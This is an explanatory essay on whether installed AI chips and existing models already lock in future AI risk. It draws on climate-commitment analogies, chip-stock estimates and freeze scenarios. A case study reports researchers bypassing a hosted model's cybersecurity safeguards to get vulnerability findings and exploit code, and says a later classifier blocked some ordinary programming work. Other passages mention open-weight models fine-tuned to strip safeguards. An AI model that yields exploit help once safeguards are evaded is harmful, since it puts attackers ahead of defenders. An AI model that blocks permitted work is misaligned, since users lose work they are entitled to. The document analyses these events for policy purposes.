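# Whether existing AI models and installed compute already fix future AI risk

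## What it means for future AI risk to be already committed

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), committed risk is the risk that would remain if nobody installed another AI chip or trained another model. Some hold that most of the harm people fear from AI could still happen, since enough chips are running and enough models are in circulation. Others hold that very little of it could, since nobody has built the dangerous systems yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, covers several kinds of harm: malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and, at the extreme, systems that escape anyone's control) and wider effects such as the loss of jobs.

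The AI models discussed here learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when the model makes mistakes. The numbers that record these strengths are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A hosted model runs only on computers that its developer controls or contracts for, so the developer can cut off access. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an analysis of policy on open-weight models, points out that people can then copy and redistribute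 those weights indefinitely.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the number of chips installed. A flow is the rate at which people or processes add to the stock or take away from it, such as chips installed or scrapped per year. One equation connects them:

change in stock = inflow − outflow

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10 million AI chips, installs 4 million a year and scraps 1 million. After a year it has 13 million. In the second year sales collapse and it installs only 2 million, but the stock still rises to 14 million. The stock shrinks only if installations fall below 1 million a year. If they stop, the country still has 13 million chips a year later, and how fast the number falls after that depends only on the outflow, which is the number of chips scrapped each year. A stock with no outflow stays the same size indefinitely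 after the inflow stops.

*Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009) showed that highly educated people often cannot work out how even such a simple system behaves. In one task, 173 graduate students who had all taken calculus saw a graph of the people entering and leaving a department store over half an hour. Nearly everyone could identify the minute when most people came in (96%) and when most left (95%), but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The store is fullest when the two lines cross, because until then more people come in than go out. But 29% picked the minute when arrivals most exceeded departures. They had assumed that a stock moves in step with its flow, an error called the correlation heuristic. Most adults make the same mistake about greenhouse gases, believing that the concentration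 in the air can level off while emissions still exceed what nature removes.

The heuristic does work in one case, when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then tends to grow exponentially too. Someone who confuses deliveries of AI chips with the total number of AI chips will therefore not notice the mistake as long as deliveries keep growing at a steady rate. The mistake becomes apparent only when deliveries slow or stop, which is the case we consider when we ask about committed risk.

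### How climate science made commitment precise

Climate scientists have spent longer on a question of the same form: how much warming is still to come from what people have already emitted or built? The United Nations' panel on climate science, the IPCC, gives separate names to different versions of it in the glossary of its sixth assessment report. The constant composition commitment is the further climate change that would follow if the make-up of the atmosphere stayed fixed. The zero emissions commitment is the further warming that would follow if emissions fell to zero. (There is also a constant emissions commitment, for a world that goes on emitting at an unchanging rate.)

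In *Will global warming 'stop' as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*, Hausfather (2021) explains that models tend to show about 0.4 to 0.5 °C of further warming over the next few centuries if concentrations stay fixed. If CO2 emissions fall to zero, the best estimate is no further warming over the following century, give or take 0.3 °C. In both cases the oceans continue to warm and so take up less heat from the air, which raises surface temperatures. But once emissions stop, land and sea also keep absorbing CO2 that people emitted earlier, so the concentration falls, and by chance the two effects roughly cancel out. To hold the concentration constant, people would have to keep emitting CO2, at first at about 30% of the rate when Hausfather wrote. Much of the talk of warming "in the pipeline" came from confusing the two scenarios.

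How much warming is already committed under "zero emissions" depends on which emissions stop. If emissions of aerosols (particles that reflect sunlight) stop along with those of CO2, the world ends up about 0.4 °C warmer than if only CO2 emissions stop. If all greenhouse gas emissions stop but aerosol emissions continue, it ends up about 0.5 °C cooler by 2100. The commitment also depends on what is measured. Even if surface temperature stayed flat, the sea would keep rising for centuries, by at least 80 cm according to some estimates that Hausfather cites. *A committed fourfold increase in ocean oxygen loss* makes a similar argument about ocean oxygen.

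Other studies count the emissions still to come from machines that already exist, rather than the gas already in the air. They assume that the owner of a working power station will normally keep burning fuel in it until it wears out. Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010), in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*, put these committed emissions at 496 gigatonnes of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, updated the count to the end of 2018 and found 658 gigatonnes, with a range of 226 to 1,479. Power plants still being planned, permitted or built would add another 188 (37 to 427). The total of 846 gigatonnes far exceeds what the world could still emit and keep a 66% chance (420 gigatonnes) or a 50% chance (580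 gigatonnes) of holding warming to 1.5 °C.

That wide range comes mostly from assumptions about what owners will do. The central estimate of 658 gigatonnes assumes that power plants run for 40 years and light vehicles for 15, as they have in the past. If power and industrial plants instead lasted 20 years and ran at 20% of capacity, the total for all existing infrastructure would drop to around 200 gigatonnes. If they lasted 60 years and ran at 80%, it would rise to almost 1,500. The central estimate is therefore a forecast that assumes people go on as before, and owners or governments could lower the total by retiring plants early.

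*Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* (Smith, Forster and colleagues, 2019), published the same year, seems to contradict Tong and colleagues. Smith and colleagues found a 64% chance that warming peaks below 1.5 °C if owners retire each plant or vehicle at the end of its design life and replace it with something carbon-free. Their central scenario has 195 gigatonnes of carbon still to come, or about 714 gigatonnes of CO2, slightly more than the 658 of Tong and colleagues. The two teams hardly disagree about what the existing machines would emit, but they assess the resulting warming differently. Tong and colleagues compared their total with a carbon budget from the IPCC, while Smith and colleagues ran theirs through a simple climate model in which other pollutants decline along with the CO2. Two sides arguing over whether today's chips already commit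 the world to an AI catastrophe can likewise agree on the number of chips and disagree about what those chips can bring about.

Smith and colleagues also found that starting the phase-out in 2030 instead of 2018 raised median warming by about 0.25 °C, and that more than half of the model runs then exceeded 1.5 °C even with faster retirement. A statement about what is already committed therefore needs a date, because each year of further building raises the amount.

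### Four stocks and three freezes

For AI, at least four stocks matter. The most familiar is chips, which companies buy and install, and which leave the stock when they fail or their owners retire them. The second is model weights, which developers add to by training models. Developers can delete the weights of a hosted model but cannot recall those of an open-weight one. The third is published algorithms, the methods for building and running models. This stock grows with research and rarely shrinks, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. The fourth is the organisations and users that depend on AI. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, at least 700 million people used leading systems every week, but adoption was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

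Three hypothetical halts help distinguish the possibilities. In a chip freeze, nobody installs more AI chips, but training and research continue. In a training freeze, nobody starts a new large training run, but people may still adapt existing models and run them. A full freeze allows no new chips, no new training and no research on better algorithms. The table shows which way each stock could move.

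| Stock | Chip freeze | Training freeze | Full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shrinks as chips fail | Can grow | Shrinks as chips fail |
| Weights | Can grow | Grows only through adapted versions of existing models | No new models; copies can still spread |
| Published algorithms | Can grow | Can grow | Stays as it is |
| Dependent organisations and users | Can grow | Can grow | Can grow |

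The question at the start of this section assumes no further chips and no further models, but leaves open whether research continues. That makes a large difference to the answer, because better methods can get more capability from the same chips. Capabilities could also keep improving under a training freeze. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from using more computing power each time a model produces an answer. People could continue to do both with existing weights.

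None of the freezes prevents a hospital, a bank or a criminal group from adopting a model that is already available (bottom row of the table), so exposure to AI could keep rising for years after everything else had stopped.

Anyone who talks of "freezing" the hardware should state whether owners may replace chips that fail. Under a strict freeze they may not, and the stock declines. A looser rule that allowed one-for-one replacement would keep the number of chips constant, but only through continued deliveries, just as holding the atmosphere's composition constant requires continued emissions. If the replacements were faster than the originals, total computing capacity would also rise.

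### A minimum, a range or a fixed outcome

People who argue that existing AI already fixes future AI risk may be making any of three claims, and they often shift between them.

In the most modest sense, future AI risk is already committed because existing models and installed compute set a minimum level of risk. Criminals who have downloaded a model that writes convincing scam messages will still have it even if AI development is frozen. The minimum differs by type of harm. Bengio and colleagues describe misuse of AI for fraud and blackmail as well documented, but they judge that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. On that judgement, the committed risk was clearly above zero for fraud and low for loss of control, provided that nobody could have made the existing models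 much more capable. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, and developers have since trained stronger models.

A different claim is that the existing stock of models and compute narrows the range of outcomes. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later decision can make the developer their sole holder again. The remaining outcomes may still differ enormously, from a world that never gets past today's models to one with systems far beyond them.

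The strongest claim is that existing models and compute fix the outcome, so that nothing people add, hold back or remove from now on would change it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of some catastrophe in the next fifty years is 2% under a full freeze and 20% if development continues unhindered. The existing stock then accounts for 2 percentage points, and the other 18 depend on what people have yet to do. Someone defending the strongest claim would have to show that the two figures are nearly the same, not just that the lower one is above zero.

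The 2% is not always a true minimum either. It assumes that nobody reduces the stock, and the fall from 658 to around 200 gigatonnes under shorter lifetimes and lower use shows how much that assumption can matter, although existing plants can also attract political support that keeps them running, as work on carbon lock-in describes. It also assumes that no addition would make the world safer. A future model might find and repair software flaws that today's models can already exploit, and a freeze would then leave those flaws in place. According to Bengio and colleagues, it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity.

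### Where the carbon comparison fails

Carbon budgets work because the warming from CO2 is close to proportional to cumulative emissions and depends little on their timing. *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (2020) shows that a budget makes sense even without proportionality, so long as the same total gives about the same warming whatever the timing of emissions. Some AI harms may behave a little like this. For example, AI-written fraud probably grows with the number of people who use models to commit it. But a catastrophe may depend on a threshold, such as the point at which a system can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a thousand copies of a model without that ability do not necessarily add up to one that has it.

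The difference can be written out. Call C₀ the highest capability that people could draw from the existing stocks under a given freeze, and C* the capability at which a particular catastrophe becomes possible. If C* lies above C₀, the committed risk of that catastrophe is zero, no matter how many chips exist. If C* lies at or below C₀, the catastrophe could happen with no further additions. Nobody knows where C* lies, so

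committed risk = P(C* ≤ C₀) × P(catastrophe, given that C* ≤ C₀)

where P stands for probability. An extra gigatonne of CO2 does about as much as the one before it. An extra data centre might make no difference to this sum, or it might carry C₀ past C* and make nearly all the difference. The order of events matters as well, since a society that has prepared its defences before anyone reaches C* is in a better position than one that has not, even if both end up with the same chips and models. The contrast with the climate is one of degree: the IPCC also recognises thresholds beyond which the climate system behaves in a qualitatively different way.

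The comparison is also weak because chips wear out, while some of the CO2 that people emit will still be in the air in tens of thousands of years. In that respect chips are more like power stations, or methane, most of which leaves the atmosphere within about 12 years. How much harm a shrinking stock of chips does depends on how long they last and on the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that the harm occurs.

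Weights differ from the water in a bathtub in the opposite way, because they can multiply without any further contribution from the developer. Deleting 999 of 1,000 copies removes nothing important, since anyone with the last copy can replace the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread of open-weight models as quick and irreversible, with nobody able to monitor it centrally. It notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (trained them a little further) specifically to disable their safeguards. It is therefore more useful to count the distinct models with at least one copy beyond the developer's reach than to count copies. The number of copies matters mainly insofar as there are chips to run them. A lasting decline in working chips would limit how many copies could run at once, but it would not remove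 any models.

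## How large the installed stock of AI chips is and how fast it is replaced

Chip companies seldom disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell, so outsiders estimate how many exist. The most complete public count is probably *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It covers the largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and measures their combined output in H100-equivalents. Epoch converts each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

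The total stock of AI chips stood at more than 15 million when Epoch opened its database in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. That total included Nvidia's figures only to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a total of roughly 20 million with the rest of the year added. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity in a year. At that pace, the total would have grown from 20 million to about 40 million by the end of September 2026.

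(Companies had also shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. That the two totals nearly match is a coincidence, since some of those chips are much weaker than an H100 and others much stronger.)

### From company accounts to a chip count

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how that revenue splits among chip models, partly from the company's remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price, which for the H100 family was between $22,000 and $35,000 depending on the year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that up to October 2025, excluding China, the company shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch's method gives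 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell.

The other companies' chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's own chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles their production, and a model of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei it combines analysts' estimates, and it has least confidence in its numbers for Amazon. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The database's total omits smaller designers and anything sold before 2022, which biases it downward, but it still includes chips that owners have retired, which biases it upward.

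The gap between the chips suppliers have delivered and the chips that are running is larger. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year, which supports the higher estimate. But Nvidia may record a sale before the chips reach a data centre, for instance when it sells to a server manufacturer.

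An H100-equivalent also measures only a chip's theoretical performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, once memory and communication between chips are taken into account, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw 8-bit operations. For risks that depend mainly on large numbers of agents, the stock is therefore growing faster than a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

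### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share includes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates totaled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

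The companies that build the leading AI models mostly do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of these companies were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
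| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and systems largely unrelated to chatbots, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram.

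OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that together they accounted for 15 to 20% of working capacity at the end of 2025, so in principle they could use about five times as much without anyone installing another chip, provided they outbid everyone else. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that previously served its competitor xAI. Even if a chip freeze capped the world's total, the largest developers could keep expanding their use until they had taken over most of the remaining capacity.

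### Today's chips as a share of the future stock

Suppose that capacity grows by a factor g each year and that owners retire nothing. After t years the stock is gᵗ times as large as today, so

today's stock as a share of the future stock = g⁻ᵗ

Epoch AI estimates in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) that global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If it kept growing at 3.3 times a year, today's chips would make up 30% of capacity in one year and 9% in two.

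That growth rate describes deliveries rather than the installed stock, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to the capacity sold in each quarter (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). The difference matters little while deliveries grow at a steady rate, but their growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, deliveries grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

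The stock responds slowly to such a change. It tripled in 2025, although companies added only 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024. If tripling brought it to 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million of them arrived during the year. If deliveries in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, another 33 million will arrive and the stock will reach 53 million. That is 2.7 times its size a year earlier, close to the 2.6 that Epoch reported in November. If deliveries grow at the same rate in 2027, they will add 83 million and bring the stock to about 137 million. Chips delivered by the end of 2025 would then be 15% of the stock, rather than 9%.

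Under the assumptions in the table's last row, companies keep spending what they spent in 2025, and deliveries of computing power grow only because chips offer about 30% more of it per dollar each year, the rate of improvement Epoch finds in past data.

| Assumption | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 4.1 times a year | 24% | 6% |
| Stock grows 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% |
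| Stock grows 2.6 times a year | 38% | 15% |
| Spending stays at its 2025 level | 54% | 33% |

Even if investment stopped growing, the chips delivered by the end of 2025 would make up only a third of the stock two years later. Errors in Epoch's count affect this share less than they affect the total. If Epoch has overestimated every year's sales by the same proportion, the share does not change.

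An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia, provides a precedent. The Ampere generation (the A100 and its relatives) supplied 87% of the installed computing power of Nvidia chips at the end of 2022 and 21% at the end of 2024. Its share fell because Nvidia sold so many H100s in those two years that the whole stock more than quadrupled. Hardly any of the decline came from scrapping, and the total computing power of the Ampere chips rose slightly.

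The formula compares the size of today's stock with that of the future stock. The share of the future stock made up of today's chips will be a little lower, because some will have left service. If chips stay in service for five years on average and deliveries grow 2.5-fold each year, chips from before 2026 would supply about 12% of working capacity at the end of 2027.

### What would remain under a chip freeze

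A chip freeze turns the calculation round, since nothing arrives and only retirements matter. The simplest model assumes that owners lose or retire the same proportion of the remaining chips every year. If L is the mean service life in years, then

stock after t years = initial stock × e^(−t/L)

where e is about 2.718. With a mean life of five years, 55% of the stock is left after three years and 14% after ten. The stock falls to half its size after about three and a half years.

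In describing its method for Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years likely, but elsewhere it calls the exact figures controversial. The next table shows the remaining stock for different service lives. The 20-year row is a hypothetical case in which 5% of chips break each year and owners keep using all the others.

| Mean service life | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
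|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 72% | 37% | 19% | 4% |
| 5 years | 82% | 55% | 37% | 14% |
| 6 years | 85% | 61% | 43% | 19% |
| 20 years (invented) | 95% | 86% | 78% | 61% |

The installed stock would be only 15% of the total expected in two years, but it could still keep more than half of its capacity three years into a freeze.

Assuming a constant rate probably overstates the early losses, because it treats a new chip as no more likely to survive the year than an old one, and most of the stock is new. Epoch's growth figures imply that about two thirds of the capacity at the end of 2025 had arrived that year and another quarter in 2024. If every chip lasted exactly five years, about 91% of that capacity would remain three years into a freeze that began at the end of 2025, about 67% after four years, and none after five. A constant rate with the same mean lifetime gives larger losses in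 the first few years but leaves some capacity in the tenth. Real chips presumably fall between the two.

Choosing a service life is harder, because a chip can break, or its owner can decide that it is no longer worth the electricity and space it uses. Most arguments about how long AI chips last concern the second case, which depends on what else the owner could buy. Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, a new chip does more than five times as much work per watt as a five-year-old one, so a company that is short of power has good reason to replace old chips that still work.

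According to the same Epoch overview, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years for Nvidia's V100 and later designs, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. This period covers only a design's use in frontier training, the most demanding job, and it starts when the chip goes on sale, not when a particular buyer installs it. Chips no longer used for frontier training are usually used for other work.

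Under a chip freeze nobody could buy a better chip, so the main reason for retiring a working one would disappear. Owners would also have a strong incentive to repair faulty servers and strip broken ones for parts. Evidence from the 2026 shortage is consistent with this. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% that year, even though better new chips were still arriving. The three-to-six-year range comes from a period of rapid replacement, so as an estimate of how long chips would last in a freeze, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

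How much longer the chips would last depends on how often they fail as they age. Over 90% of the capacity at the end of 2025 was less than two years old, so there is little experience of large fleets in their sixth or tenth year, and the later columns of the table are much less certain than the earlier ones. The table could also err in the opposite direction, since chips that run hot around the clock might start to fail in large numbers at an age that few have reached.

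### Chips on order

When a freeze begins, many more chips will be planned but not yet running in a data centre. They resemble the power plants under construction that Tong and colleagues counted separately from existing ones. Whether they count as committed stock depends on how easily someone could still stop them from coming into use.

The chips closest to use are those that suppliers have delivered but nobody has switched on. At the end of 2025 there were between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents of these, depending on which of Epoch's two installation times is used. A strict freeze on installation would leave them in warehouses and cost their owners tens of billions of dollars, since companies were paying that much for each quarter's chips. A freeze on sales would still allow them to be installed.

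OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing capacity in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity, due to come online over a number of years. What a customer would owe for breaking such a contract depends on its terms, which can't be inferred from these totals. But cancelling a rental agreement does not remove any chips. If the cloud company has already bought them, it can rent them to someone else. If it has not, it may cancel its own order, but another buyer is likely to buy those chips while leading AI companies want more than they can get. Cancellations reduce the total number of chips only when many buyers withdraw at once or when something limits the supply itself.

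Plans for future spending are the easiest to abandon. OpenAI has forecast internally that its data centres will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. It faces no penalty for missing that forecast. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) by about 70% a year and have told investors to expect similar growth in 2026, but they can also revise their plans until they sign the orders.

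Buildings, power supplies and chip factories lie somewhere in between. A company that has built a data centre and secured electricity for it cannot get most of that money back by leaving it empty, so each stage it completes gives it a stronger reason to install the chips. If the grid cannot supply enough electricity, the chips sit unused, but they can go into service as soon as the connection is ready.

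Exempting chips already on order from a freeze can change the size of the frozen stock more than any dispute about how long chips last. If a freeze had begun at the end of 2025 but let companies install everything due to arrive in 2026, the stock would have peaked at about 53 million H100-equivalents instead of 20 million.

### Whether lead times will slow the growth

Some of the growth in the tables above may never happen. Epoch AI argues that investment in computing power will slow as projects become larger, because larger projects take longer to go from planning to deployment. It estimates that this lead time increases with the amount a single AI developer invests.

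| Main constraint | Investment by one developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

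Longer projects slow growth more because Epoch thinks investors won't pay for several rounds of growth at once, since returns are uncertain and an overestimate could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch expects investors to increase the scale by perhaps ten times, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next step. Each tenfold increase lengthens the wait by about a year. Epoch applied this to OpenAI's computing stock, which was then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2 times a year by value. On that trend, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until around 2035.

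Epoch gives several reasons the slowdown could be weaker. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes a year or two. Companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could pay for many stages at once. With better tests of a model's economic value, investors might also not have to wait for actual sales. Epoch still expects some slowdown, but says the delay for each tenfold increase might be only four months.

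So far the data show little sign of a slowdown. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the original argument. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Worldwide chip deliveries show some signs of slowing further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that it may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

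Limits on spending may be a better reason to expect slower growth. AI companies' capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and already absorbs most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. The leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the existing chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers that together start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the total hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling their capacity every year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending annually, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

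The faster the stock grows, the more time each year of delay adds to the return to an earlier level. If the stock grows by a factor g in a year and a freeze then begins, attrition takes L × ln g years to undo that growth, where L is the mean service life and ln is the natural logarithm. With a mean service life of five years and growth of 2.6 times a year, undoing one year of growth takes almost five years. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, it would take about two years.

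## Which trained models can be withdrawn and which cannot

Trained models, unlike chips, don't wear out, so they remain available until someone withdraws them. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not, in practice, an open-weight one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take one of the world's leading hosted models offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with a more capable model called Mythos 5. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified some software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls and ordered Anthropic to block access for all foreign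 nationals. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about whether this was necessary. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem. Anthropic said that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce similar code. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that Fable 5 added to what people could already do. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that had published the weights of the two previous versions. If people have already downloaded a model with the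 same ability, switching off Fable 5 does not take that ability away from them. But the comparison rests on tests by Anthropic, which had an interest in getting Fable 5 restored.

To end the suspension, Anthropic added a classifier, a separate AI system that screens what users type, and left the model unchanged. When the classifier detects a prompt linked to the reported technique, it blocks the request and sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this works in more than 99% of test cases. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement once Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 returned only to a limited number of vetted American organisations that work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

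Users had no access to Fable 5 for those 19 days, and some thought it was weaker when it returned. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and that the classifier sometimes blocked ordinary programming work. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified that figure, but a large fall is plausible if many of the test questions went to Opus 4.8 instead.

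The order stopped people from using Fable 5 but did not remove it from the stock of models. Anthropic still had the weights, so it could restore access quickly. A permanent withdrawal would have required Anthropic to delete every copy, or a government to make sure nobody ran one.

A withdrawal can also drive users towards models that nobody can withdraw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists as one benefit of open-weight models that providers cannot change or discontinue them. After the American restrictions in June, demand rose for European models outside the reach of US export controls, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian report on the French developer Mistral.

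### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Developers often announce an open-weight model or offer it through their own service before they publish the weights, and until then they can still decide not to release them. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights in early November (Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for further safety tests because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It published them on 25 August, three days earlier than expected (noze's *GLM-5.3*).

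If Moonshot had decided a week after the upload that publication was a mistake, it could have deleted the files from its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That would have stopped further downloads from there, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have had a working copy, which can run without the developer's permission or an internet connection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, concludes that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

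A recall would also have to cover models that other people have made from the original. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's figures. Many derivatives are slightly altered or compressed copies, so they keep most of what the original could do. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Deleting the Chinese originals would not have removed these American versions.

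About 86% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of all models there account for 99.2% of downloads. A developer might be able to withdraw a model by deleting it if they noticed a mistake within minutes or if hardly anyone wanted the model. But a government would mainly want to recall capable models, which people rush to download.

Open-weight models come with licences, which are sometimes restrictive. Moonshot lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to it and has revenue of more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Amazon set a similar threshold for resellers of Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). A developer can enforce such terms against a company it can identify and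 sue, but it can do little about an anonymous user, and even a successful lawsuit doesn't delete the copies people already have.

Stolen weights cannot be withdrawn either. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can still run it after the developer suspends every customer account, and can do so without the classifiers and monitoring, which stay on the developer's servers. If the thief keeps the copy secret, fewer people can use it than if the developer had published the weights, but the developer may not know the copy exists, and the thief can publish it at any time. The files are also small enough to hide, since the full-precision version of Ergo takes up 2.22 terabytes and fits on a single external hard drive. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model only if nobody has stolen its weights.

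### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

The classifier that ended the Fable 5 suspension would not have worked for an open-weight model, because a classifier is a separate program and people who run the weights on their own computers can choose not to run it. Monitoring users and banning those who misuse the model would not work either, since both require control over access. When Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, it warned that the weights did not include the protections on its own servers and that anyone hosting the model needed to supply their own.

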